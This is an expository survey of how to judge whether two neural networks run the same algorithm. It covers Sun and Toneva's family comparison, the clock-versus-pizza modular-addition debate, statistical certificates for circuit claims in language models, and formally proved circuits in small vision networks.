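Sometimes the specification is a working system instead of a written algorithm. Suppose engineers have studied a network and trust it, and then train a larger one for the same task. If the new network works the same way, much of what they learned about the old one still applies. Equal outputs do not show that the two work the same way. Strong equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense would, but establishing it requires a criterion for when two algorithms are the same, and Pylyshyn had no full theory of when they are.

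### Whether a single criterion exists

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that nobody will find a precise relation that holds between two programs exactly when they express the same algorithm. Such a relation is needed for what seems a natural definition of an algorithm, as a class of equivalent programs that do the same thing in the same way, perhaps in different languages. The relation has to be transitive, so if P is equivalent to Q and Q to R, then P is equivalent to R.

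Their first example is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, and another only subtracts. For 100 and 15, the answer takes three divisions or eight subtractions. The subtracting version is slower, but a child who cannot divide can follow it. Most mathematicians call both Euclid's algorithm. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two programs no longer differ.

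Whether two programs run the same algorithm can also depend on what someone wants to do with them. To compute f(g(x)), a program can compute g(x) once and store it, or recompute each character of g(x) whenever f needs it, which is slower but uses less memory. A programmer whose device has little memory will call these different algorithms, while someone with a large computer may call the difference an implementation detail.

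Even for one person with one purpose, it is doubtful that being the same algorithm is a transitive relation. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small piles, sorting each pile by insertion and merging the piles. This is mergesort if each pile holds one paper and insertion sort if a single pile holds them all. Making the piles slightly larger hardly seems to change the algorithm, yet doing so enough times turns mergesort into insertion sort.

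Networks allow similar chains, for example from network A to network C. For any t from 0 to 1, let

```
N_t(x)  =  (1 + t)·ReLU(x) + (1 − t)·ReLU(−x) − t·x
```

For positive x this is (1 + t)x − tx = x, and for negative x it is −(1 − t)x − tx = −x, so all of these networks return |x|. The network is A when t = 0 and C when t = 1. Raising t from 0 to 1 in a thousand steps of 0.001 turns A into C without changing any output. If "same algorithm" is transitive, then either A and C run the same algorithm or at least one of these steps changed it.

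This is a strong argument against a criterion that matches everyone's intuitions for every purpose, but it does not rule out a precise criterion for one purpose. Whether the network uses the skip connection changes at the first step of the chain, and whether it uses a unit for the negative part changes at the last. An engineer may have good reason to care about either. Udi Boker made a related objection to Blass and colleagues. He argued that once someone has fixed what counts as a single step, programs that go through the same states in the same way run the same algorithm. They replied that the two versions of Euclid's algorithm fail this test, though people can reasonably call them the same. That is a problem for a definition meant to capture ordinary usage, but not for an engineer who deliberately chooses a stricter criterion.

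*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm, for functional programs, as a set of execution traces. Under this definition, two differently written programs that return a Boolean unchanged express the same algorithm. One could also measure the distance between programs instead of seeking a yes-or-no answer. Blass and colleagues noted that there was no natural measure of distance on programs, but a later paper with the same main title as theirs, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), defines one. A chain of small changes is then no longer paradoxical, because small distances can add up to a large one.

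### Comparing families of networks

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, presents a method for comparing two networks' algorithms without first finding out what either algorithm is. It treats two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The method therefore compares two families of networks:

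1. For each network, find components that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter these components to produce variants. The parts that matter stay as they were, so each variant should still run the original algorithm.
3. Pick two variants from each family and record their internal activations on the same inputs.
4. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly a linear map predicts one's activations from the other's, taking the worse of the two directions.
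5. For each family, check whether its two variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant from the other family.

The program repeats this for n rounds. Each round has two checks, one per family, and s is the total number that succeed. The score is

```
1 − |s/n − 1|
```

If the families are the same, each check succeeds about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If they are far apart, every check succeeds, so s is 2n and the score is 0.

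A score of 1 does not strictly prove that the families match. Suppose one network's variants are almost identical, and the other's are scattered all around them. A scattered variant can then be closer to the tight cluster than to another scattered variant. The check always succeeds for the tight family and always fails for the scattered one, so the score is 1 even though the families are easy to tell apart. Reporting the two success rates separately would expose this.

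The linear map also limits which differences the method can detect. The values inside A and those inside C are linear functions of each other, so an unrestricted linear comparison finds no difference between the two networks, though the formal definition complicates this by limiting how much the map may magnify its input. The comparison does distinguish A from the 6,000-unit lookup network, because no linear map can recover thousands of independent values from two.

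### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva tested the method on six algorithms they wrote for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list. One of these then checks that neighbours all differ by the same amount, and another checks that even and odd numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are equal.

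In the study, each algorithm was written as a RASP program and compiled into a transformer. For each algorithm, 100 variants were then trained so that interventions had the same effects as in the compiled network. The variants had two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. Variants of the same algorithm scored high against each other. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, which usually means that a variant was closer to its own family in nearly 80% of the checks. Sorting against counting scored 0.01, which means that a variant was almost always closer to its own family.

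The intermediate score is reasonable, since the four sorting algorithms share their first step. But the test did not hold behaviour completely fixed, because the networks were all at least 96% accurate and two could therefore disagree on several percent of the inputs. One of the written recipes is also incomplete, because ten copies of the number 2 have equal differences between neighbours.

The second test used language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, which had to complete sentences with the right name, as in the earlier example about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of all sizes use a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the outputs those heads would produce if the names in the sentence were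 exchanged. The average score was 0.13 across the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

This agrees with the earlier studies, and suggests that engineers could examine Pythia-160M instead of a model more than fifteen times its size. But the families also differ in their training data and design, which could make their activations differ even if they ran the same algorithm. Two of the smaller Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, for unclear reasons.

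No fixed threshold separates "same" from "different". In another experiment, GPT-2's next-word prediction scored 0.48 against its labelling of parts of speech. These two tasks are different, yet their score was higher than the average for two sorting algorithms.

### What the comparison assumes

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate the distance d between two networks' activations to the distance between their algorithms. The distance between algorithms is the farthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. In simplified form,

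```
distance  ≤  d + κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ
distance  ≥  (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1)
```

The terms κ₁ and κ₂ measure, for each algorithm, how far apart two of its implementations can be. If both are 5, even identical activations show only that the algorithms are within 10 of each other. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence of a shared algorithm when the algorithms leave many implementation details open.

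The other terms come from the theorem's conditions. The two networks' outputs may differ by at most Δ on the task. Each layer's activations must predict the output linearly, and the output must predict them, with errors below δ₁ and δ₂. The activations must also reveal, to within ω, the parts of the mechanism that define the distance. A small change in the mechanism may change the activations by at most L times as much. To conclude from a large d that the algorithms differ, one must establish that L and the error terms are small.

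In practice, the method depends most on knowing which components matter. This is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because the tester only has to identify some components that the network can do without. But the result depends on which components the tester chooses. Network D counts as running the same algorithm as A if the tester may alter D's extra unit freely, but not on a domain where that unit matters.

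Choosing what may vary therefore also sets the level of description. An appendix to the paper proves that asking only whether two networks match at some level does not avoid this choice, because any two networks with the same outputs match at the coarsest level, where the whole computation is a single step. For any such pair, a third network can also run both in parallel and average their answers, and each of the original two is a valid description of it.

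A one-to-one translation between two networks' internal states does not show that they run the same algorithm if each network has one unused component. A single real number can encode any finite list of real numbers, roughly by interleaving their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. The translation can therefore pack everything one network computes into the other's unused component. Unless the level of description is fixed, two such networks count as running the same algorithm whenever they give the same outputs.

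### The clock and the pizza

A dispute about modular addition shows that whether two networks run the same algorithm can depend on the level of description. Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. A tester can check all 3,481 pairs of inputs, and the two networks they studied most closely added every pair correctly.

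Both networks place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w is 2πk/59, for a whole number k that training selects. In the clock algorithm, the network adds the two angles:

```
cos w(a+b)  =  cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a+b)  =  sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
score of c  =  cos w(a+b−c)
```

The score is highest when c is the correct sum. This algorithm must multiply values from different inputs, which attention makes possible.

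In the pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint M of the two points instead:

```
M  =  cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )
```

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network has to find out which slice of the disc M lies in. For this it needs only sums and absolute values, which ReLU units can compute just as network A does. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, subtracting the absolute values of M's two coordinates gives approximately

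```
|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b)
```

A similar combination gives the sine, and the score of c is then about |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

The extra factor makes the score depend on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock face, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite. For exact opposites such as 9 and 3, the midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0. Networks compensate for this with several circles that have different values of k, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

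Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in a network whose attention was fixed and uniform. When they kept only one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. They classified a network with ordinary attention as a clock. Two measurements supported the distinction:

| Measurement | Uniform attention | Ordinary attention |
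|---|---|---|
| How similarly the score responds to changes in the two inputs' embeddings (maximum 100%) | 99% | 33% |
| How little the correct answer's score depends on a − b (from 0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

In "The Clock and the Pizza", networks changed from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the strength of attention gradually varied. Some networks in between may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. Only about a third of the paper's one-layer transformers represented numbers as circles.

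### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes clock and pizza as versions of one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, any whole number from 0 to 90 can be recovered from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 has the remainders 3 and 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and combining the results.

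Since 59 is prime, it can't be split up this way, but a network can do something similar with circles. A unit responds to numbers that lie close together on its circle, so each circle narrows down the possible answers, and the correct answer gets the highest total score. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for an idealised network with randomly chosen circles, the number of circles needed for the correct answer to score clearly above the rest grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

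They found that first-layer units in both kinds of transformer, and in networks without attention, closely follow the form

```
cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)
```

where φ and φ′ are constants. In many training settings, they could replace units with fitted formulas without lowering accuracy. For the later layers of transformers, the formulas also needed terms in cos w(a+b), which the networks without attention did not require.

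This supports the abstract description but does not refute Zhong and colleagues, because the two groups use "algorithm" differently. McCracken and colleagues mean the strategy of the whole network, whereas Zhong and colleagues mean the steps on a single circle. McCracken and colleagues therefore count clock and pizza circuits as different implementations of one abstract algorithm, which they compare to breadth-first search, since programmers can implement that with different data structures. Their account also assumes that each unit uses one value of k. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that this need not be true of a trained network with a single unit, so the assumption describes the networks they trained but does not hold in general.

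Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) contradict the earlier account in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza. In both, the inputs to the first-layer units on a given circle form a flat disc, which is the pizza's shape. They prove that the ideal clock cannot appear there if units have the form above and treat the two inputs symmetrically, and they conclude that it does not arise naturally in practice.

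They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of inputs each unit responds to most strongly. On a statistical measure of difference, the two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart, which was small but statistically significant. Each was 0.17 to 0.20 away from networks without attention that receive the two points side by side. On the first of Zhong and colleagues' measurements, the difference between the transformers was much larger, at 0.78, compared with 1.35 between the most dissimilar designs. Neither of those measurements always separates the two kinds of transformer, because the transformers' ranges overlap. A few units in the ordinary transformers also respond directly to the sum a + b, as a clock would.

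| What has to match | Ideal clock and pizza | Trained transformers with ordinary and uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to all 3,481 pairs | same | same, if both are fully accurate |
| Combining several circles to single out the sum | same | same |
| First-layer geometry on one circle | different | nearly the same |
| Effect of a − b on the scores | different | different on average, with overlap |

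Whether two networks count as running the same algorithm also depends on the relation used to compare them. Networks that receive the two points side by side keep all four coordinates, while the disc contains only two sums of them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard these as one family, since a linear map turns the four coordinates into the two sums. The two designs would be different under Sun and Toneva's distance, which requires a good prediction in both directions, because no linear map recovers four coordinates from two sums.

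An engineer who wants to replace a trusted network for modular addition can choose the level of comparison based on how the replacement will be used. If people will use only its answers, running all 3,481 pairs is enough. If they will also treat the winning score as a measure of confidence, the engineer needs to check how that score depends on a − b, which the same runs show. If the engineer plans to shrink the network, the number of circles it needs also matters. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles, the network with ordinary attention still answered every pair correctly, but the one with uniform attention fell to 91.4% accuracy.

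## How much internal experiments can certify

Experiments inside a network also run on a finite number of inputs. If swapping three attention heads changes the answer as predicted on 95 of 100 prompts, the true success rate could still be below 90%. *Same behavior, different mechanism*, by Diaoxuan He, Linqian Wu, Chang Kong and Haoming Peng, works out which claims about a network's mechanism such experiments can establish and how many interventions this takes.

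### Information distance

The theory uses four terms:

- The mechanism θ is the rule that fixes how a network's components respond to one another and to interventions.
- A design lists the interventions that an experimenter can make and what the experimenter can record after each.
- A claim is a statement about θ, such as "swapping these three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time".
- A certificate of level α is a procedure that may stop after any trial and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability that the procedure ever asserts it is at most α.

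To support a claim, an experimenter has to rule out the mechanisms that would make it false. Suppose a swap succeeds with probability p in the actual network and with probability q in one of these alternatives. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the actual network by p/q, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The average logarithm of this factor is

```
kl(p, q)  =  p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))
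```

It is 0 if p = q and positive otherwise. For experiments with more than two outcomes, the same average is written KL. The information distance D* is the average evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, provided the experimenter divides the trials among the available interventions in the best way:

```
D*  =  max over w of  min over θ′ of  Σ w(a)·KL(a)
```

Here w(a) is the share of trials that use intervention a. The alternative θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that falsify the claim, including limits of such mechanisms. KL(a) compares the outcomes of intervention a under θ with those under θ′.

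If D* is 0, some falsifying mechanism produces the same data, or data as close to it as one likes. No certificate then asserts the claim with probability above α, however many trials it runs. If D* is positive, the claim can be certified, but a certificate that is sure to assert it eventually needs on average at least

```
ln(1/α) / D*
```

interventions. Roughly, a 5% error level requires odds of 20 to 1, the logarithm of 20 is about 3, and each intervention adds D* on average. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the minimum is about 300.

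For example, D* is about 0.01 if a swap always succeeds and the claim is that it succeeds more than 99% of the time. This matches the 3/n bound for tests of outputs, since 300 trials without a failure limit the failure rate to about 1%. D* is also about 0.01 if the swap succeeds 94% of the time and the claim is "more than 90%". For that same claim, the minimum number of trials rises from 293 to about 1,260 if the success rate is 92%, and to about 5,230 if it is 91%. Halving a small gap between the success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

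A certificate can provably approach this minimum as α gets smaller, even if the experimenter knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand. At the usual 5% level, it often requires several times the minimum.

### When more trials do not help

Two small systems from the paper show how D* can be 0. The first is a recurrent network of four units that are each on or off. At every step, each unit is supposed to switch on if an odd number of the other three were on, and off otherwise. The four units follow this rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The second is a feed-forward chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it correctly 69.7% of the time.

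The input is the starting state of unit 1, and an experimenter reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 of the network or unit 3 of the chain. In the recurrent network, the starting state of every other unit reaches the output along two routes and cancels out. The input arrives along three routes, which has the same effect as one. Apart from mistakes, both systems therefore return the input. To combine the mistakes, we convert each reliability p to 2p − 1 and multiply:

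```
recurrent network:  0.56 · 0.60 · 0.66 · 0.70  =  0.155
chain:              0.394 · 0.394              =  0.155
```

In both systems, the output equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 57.8%, whatever the other units' starting states.

The researchers compared the systems' integrated information, φ, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. It measures how strongly a system's parts constrain one another, by finding how much a suitably chosen cut between them would weaken the system's influence on its own past and future states. The measure is contested as an account of consciousness, but it is useful here because it depends on the mechanism and can be calculated exactly for small systems. The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits, and the chain has a φ of 0. An experimenter who can only set the input and read the output after two steps can never certify that the recurrent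 network's φ is above 0. An experimenter who can record one interior unit after the first step can reach odds of 20 to 1 that it is above 0 in about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time.

This pair behaves identically only at a delay of two steps, so an experimenter who also read the corresponding outputs after one or three steps could tell the systems apart by their behaviour. But every recurrent network of this kind has a feed-forward counterpart that behaves identically at any one chosen delay, built by giving each time step its own layer of units.

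Recording a network's internal units does not help if the recording omits the relevant ones. Suppose an experimenter intervenes on a four-unit system and records only three of the units one step later. The reliability of the fourth unit does not affect these data, so mechanisms with φ as low as 0 and as high as 1.13 bits can produce the same record. Any valid 95% interval for φ must therefore be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, although φ cannot exceed 1.21 bits in a system of this size. The experimenter can narrow the interval by recording the fourth unit, but not by running more trials of the same kind.

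### How many components carry the answer

The researchers applied the same theory to circuits. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of components an experimenter must swap, using interchange interventions, for the output to follow the donor more than a stated share of the time. The rest of the network keeps running, so these components carry the information that decides the answer but may not be able to do the task alone.

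Researchers trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. In each test, the network reads three digits, an experimenter replaces some units' values with those from a run on another three digits, and the network reads three more. If the swapped units carry the parity of the count, the answer should depend on the digits from the other run and the last three. There are only 512 combinations of these nine digits, so the researchers could calculate every success rate exactly. All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but at a threshold of 90%, the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

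Language models differed in the same way. The task was again to complete sentences with the right name, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads at the last word. They had to swap three of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and two in each of five models that have the same architecture and differ from one another only in their random seed. In each of these five, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs worked.

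A different circuit size does not by itself show a different algorithm, because the size depends on the threshold. GPT-2 small's best set of three heads succeeds 90.5% of the time. At a threshold of 91%, it would need four heads, at least when they are chosen from the 14 most influential, and two of the other five models would need three. In the second half of one model's training, its circuit size at a 95% threshold went from two heads to three and back to two, while its accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

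Certification also takes many interventions when the success rate is close to the threshold. Certifying that three heads suffice in GPT-2 small took a median of 93,916 interventions. Certifying that two heads suffice took 391 in a model whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time.

### Certifying that some small set suffices

The certificate for such a claim works like a series of bets. Suppose the threshold is 90%. The experimenter starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.95/0.90 after every success, and multiplies it by 0.05/0.10 after every failure. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

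```
0.9 · (0.95/0.90) + 0.1 · (0.05/0.10)  =  0.95 + 0.05  =  1
```

and if the true rate is lower, the average is below 1. When the claim is false, the stake therefore has no tendency to grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter asserts the claim if the stake does reach 20. This takes 56 successes in a row, and each failure cancels about 13 successes. The full procedure combines many such bets, because the best multipliers depend on the unknown success rate.

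If there are several candidate sets, the experimenter divides the stake among them. With 42 candidates, a set that works must multiply its share by 840 instead of 20. The number of interventions needed grows with the logarithm of this factor, which rises only from 3.0 to 6.7. In the recurrent network, a claim with a gap of four percentage points took a median of 1,280 interventions, compared with the theoretical minimum of 293. A certificate that instead multiplied together the evidence about every candidate needed 5,840. To certify that some set works, the experimenter needs evidence about only one good set, whatever the success rates of the others.

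Researchers often just measure each candidate on a batch of prompts and report whether any score exceeds the threshold. *Same behavior, different mechanism* tested this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The practice produced false assertions 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. These errors persist because, even with 2,000 prompts, the random error in a score near 95% is about half a percentage point. The certificate produced no false assertions in 3,600 simulated audits of the language models.

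Bets of this kind also let an experimenter check the results as they come in. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the number of trials was fixed in advance, so an experimenter who checks after every hundred trials and stops at a favourable result will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives intervals for the score of a single proposed explanation that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. In the paper's experiments, betting reduced the number of interventions by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with simpler bounds.

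Asiaee's method also lets an experimenter focus on suspected failures, provided the calculation weights the results to match the original distribution of interventions. A certificate applies only to that distribution, because an explanation may score well when each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped and badly when the chance is 50%.

### Audits of larger models

The studies of GPT-2 small and its five counterparts drew on tables of results calculated in advance. The researchers then audited seven larger language models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, where no such tables existed. The tasks were completing sentences with the right name, recalling capital cities, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, the audit had four main stages:

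1. A search proposed small sets of heads.
2. A pilot, usually on 4,000 pairs of prompts, estimated how often each set succeeded.
3. The researchers recorded the claims they would test and the predicted cost of each.
4. They ran the certificates on new prompts, with a real intervention each time.

The experiments certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions per claim. The number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims and was typically three times the theoretical minimum. There were up to 10^26 possible sets, but this had little effect on the number of interventions needed because the certificate gave half of the stake to the first candidate, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and so on. The three failures were all claims that a set in the smallest model succeeds more than 98% of the time. The most frequently tested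 sets succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time, too close to the threshold to settle with 200,000 interventions.

The researchers registered a claim only if its set had already beaten the threshold by more than 0.2 percentage points in the pilot, so the 220 out of 223 figure does not mean that proposed circuits are nearly always right. The 5% error level applies to each claim separately, so it would allow about 11 of 220 false claims to be certified. However, all 220 certified sets exceeded their thresholds again on a separate sample. The audits are good evidence that researchers can confirm a promising circuit with a predictable amount of work.

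### Certifying that no smaller set suffices

To claim that three heads are the minimum, an auditor also has to rule out every single head and every pair. If K candidates have success rates μ₁, …, μ_K and the threshold is τ, the information distances for the two kinds of claim are

```
some set exceeds τ:   D*  =  the largest kl(μᵢ, τ) among sets above τ
every set is below τ: D*  =  1 / (1/kl(μ₁, τ) + … + 1/kl(μ_K, τ))
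```

For the claim about every set, the costs of ruling out the individual candidates add up, since any one of them could falsify it. The audits at a threshold of 90% show the difference:

| Claim | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Some set of at most k heads suffices | 100 to 14,093 |
| No single head suffices | 672 to 2,560 |
| No pair of heads suffices | about 113,000 to 331,000 |

Most pairs are easy to rule out. A pair that succeeds at least 90% of the time has at most a 1% chance of failing twice in a row, so two such failures are enough to discard a pair. With up to 165,600 pairs, however, two trials per pair can total 331,200. The large number of pairs does not call for a stricter error level, because certifying a false claim would require discarding a pair that works, and the chance of that is at most 5% for any particular pair.

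All 118 claims of this kind passed. In six of the 16 model-task combinations, the upper and lower limits on circuit size were equal, which certified an exact size. For recalling capitals, the exact size was two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three heads in the 0.5 and 3 billion parameter models of the same family, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate. Each exact size relies on two or three certificates, so its total error probability can reach 10% or 15%.

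### Circuits proved faithful on a whole region

Sampling cannot show that a circuit works on every input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof for small vision networks. They join the full network and the circuit into one network, as equivalence checkers do, and ask a solver whether the outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance δ. They consider two guarantees:

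- A circuit is input-robust if it stays within δ of the full network on every input in a region, with all other components fixed at constant values, such as 0.
- A circuit is patching-robust if its output on given inputs stays within δ of the full network's when the other components take any values they would have on some input in a region.

Network D computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x − 1000), and the circuit keeps its first two units and sets the third to 0. The circuit equals D for every x from −1000 to 1000. For x between 980 and 1020, the two can differ by up to 20, but tests at 985 and 995 would not reveal this. The circuit is also not patching-robust if the region includes the input 2000, because swapping in the third unit's value from that input lowers the output by 1000, as shown earlier.

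Hadad and colleagues built circuits by starting with the full network and trying to remove one component at a time. In the sampling version, they removed a component if the circuit still matched the network on a few images. In the proved version, they removed it only if the solver confirmed that the guarantee still held. The table shows how often the sampling version's circuits had each guarantee, and how long the proved version took.

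| Images | Components | Input-robust when found by sampling | Patching-robust when found with zeros | Time for proved circuits (input, patching) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 58.0% | 10 min, 12 min |
| Small photographs | 72 | 46.5% | 46.4% | 50 min, 90 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 38.0% | 17 min, 48 min |
| Runways | 8 | 9.5% | 57.1% | 3 min, 3 min |

The proved circuits all had the required guarantee by construction, and they were usually about the same size as the circuits found by sampling. For the digit network, the input-robust circuits had 15.8 neurons on average, compared with 12.6 for those found by sampling.

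The comparison somewhat understates how well sampling can work, because each sampled circuit had to match the network on only three images. Also searching for failures on slightly altered images would probably have caught some of the bad circuits. The results also depend on what counts as agreement. For digits, the circuit's score for the correct class could differ from the network's by up to 2, which can change the odds between two classes by a factor of about seven. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the circuit to keep the correct class ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

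The regions were small. For digits, each pixel could change by only 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, so they hardly simplified the network. Current solvers also can't handle state-of-the-art models, so this method does not yet replace the statistical certificates for language models.

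Repeated searches often return different circuits, and another kind of guarantee addresses this problem. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) runs a search many times, each on a random part of the example set. The method includes a component if nearly every run selects it, excludes it if nearly every run rejects it, and otherwise makes no decision. Suppose each run drops 90% of the examples and a decision requires more than 90% agreement. Then, with high confidence, adding, removing or replacing any four examples in the original set would not change the certified decisions. This makes the circuit less dependent on the choice of examples, but the method can still certify the wrong components if the search consistently selects them.

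### Four meanings of "minimal"

A faithful circuit can contain useless parts, and the full network is always a faithful circuit of itself. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish four kinds of minimality. Their example is a network with two binary inputs, a and b, and six components:

```
v₁ = b
v₂ = v₃ = a
v₄ = v₅ = a XOR b
v₆ = 0
```

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of a cancel, as do the two copies of a XOR b, so the output is b. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its components is always b.

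| Notion | Requirement on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | v₁ to v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

None of the first three examples meets the next, stricter requirement. The full network contains the useless v₆. The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ breaks if v₂ or v₃ alone is removed, but not if both are. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ needs both, but v₁ alone works just as well.

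Removing one component at a time works badly on this network. The search can remove v₆, but removing any one of the remaining five components then makes the circuit unfaithful, so the search stops at five when one would be enough. This can happen because adding a component to a faithful circuit may make it unfaithful. For example, v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂.

If enlarging a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, the same search always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds for circuits that must be both input-robust and patching-robust, under two assumptions. The region used for patching must contain the input region, and any values that components can have on separate inputs must also be able to occur together. The second assumption is demanding, and even network A violates it on a region with positive and negative inputs,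 because its two units are never both positive.

Under the same condition, one can find a cardinally minimal circuit without trying every subset. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. If the blocking sets are {p, q} and {q, r}, for example, that circuit contains only q. Listing only some of the blocking sets still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. Hadad and colleagues listed the blocking sets with up to three components for 50 images of digits. In some cases, the circuit from the simple search matched this limit in size, so no smaller faithful circuit existed.

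### From a certified circuit to an algorithm

None of these guarantees establishes that a certified component carries out a step of the specified algorithm. In the sentence about Mary and John, the donor prompt differs from the base only in which name it repeats. If swapping three heads makes the model follow the donor, the heads might carry the repeated name or record whether the first or second name was repeated. The swap succeeds at the same rate in both cases, and the certificate is the same.

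A different donor could separate these explanations:

```
base:   When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
donor:  When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to
```

Both prompts repeat John, but John is the second name in the base and the first in the donor. If the heads carry the name, the answer should still be Mary after the swap. If they carry the position, the model should treat the first name in the base, Mary, as the repeated one and answer John. A certificate could then put an error bound on whichever result the experimenter finds.

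One can certify how often a network passes the swaps that a proposed algorithm predicts, but the result depends on the alignment map. Under the contrived map described earlier, network A passes every swap for an algorithm that records whether x is even. After about 300 successful swaps, one could correctly certify that A passes more than 99% of such swaps. Yet no part of A computes evenness, and running more swaps would not reveal this.

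A proof of faithfulness can also miss a forbidden computation. The network A(x) + ReLU(z) − ReLU(z) breaks a rule against using z. Yet the circuit containing only A's two units is input-robust and patching-robust with δ = 0. Hadad and colleagues' definition takes all the patched values from one input at a time, so the two units that use z always receive equal values and cancel. Swapping their values one unit at a time, as described earlier, would still reveal these units.
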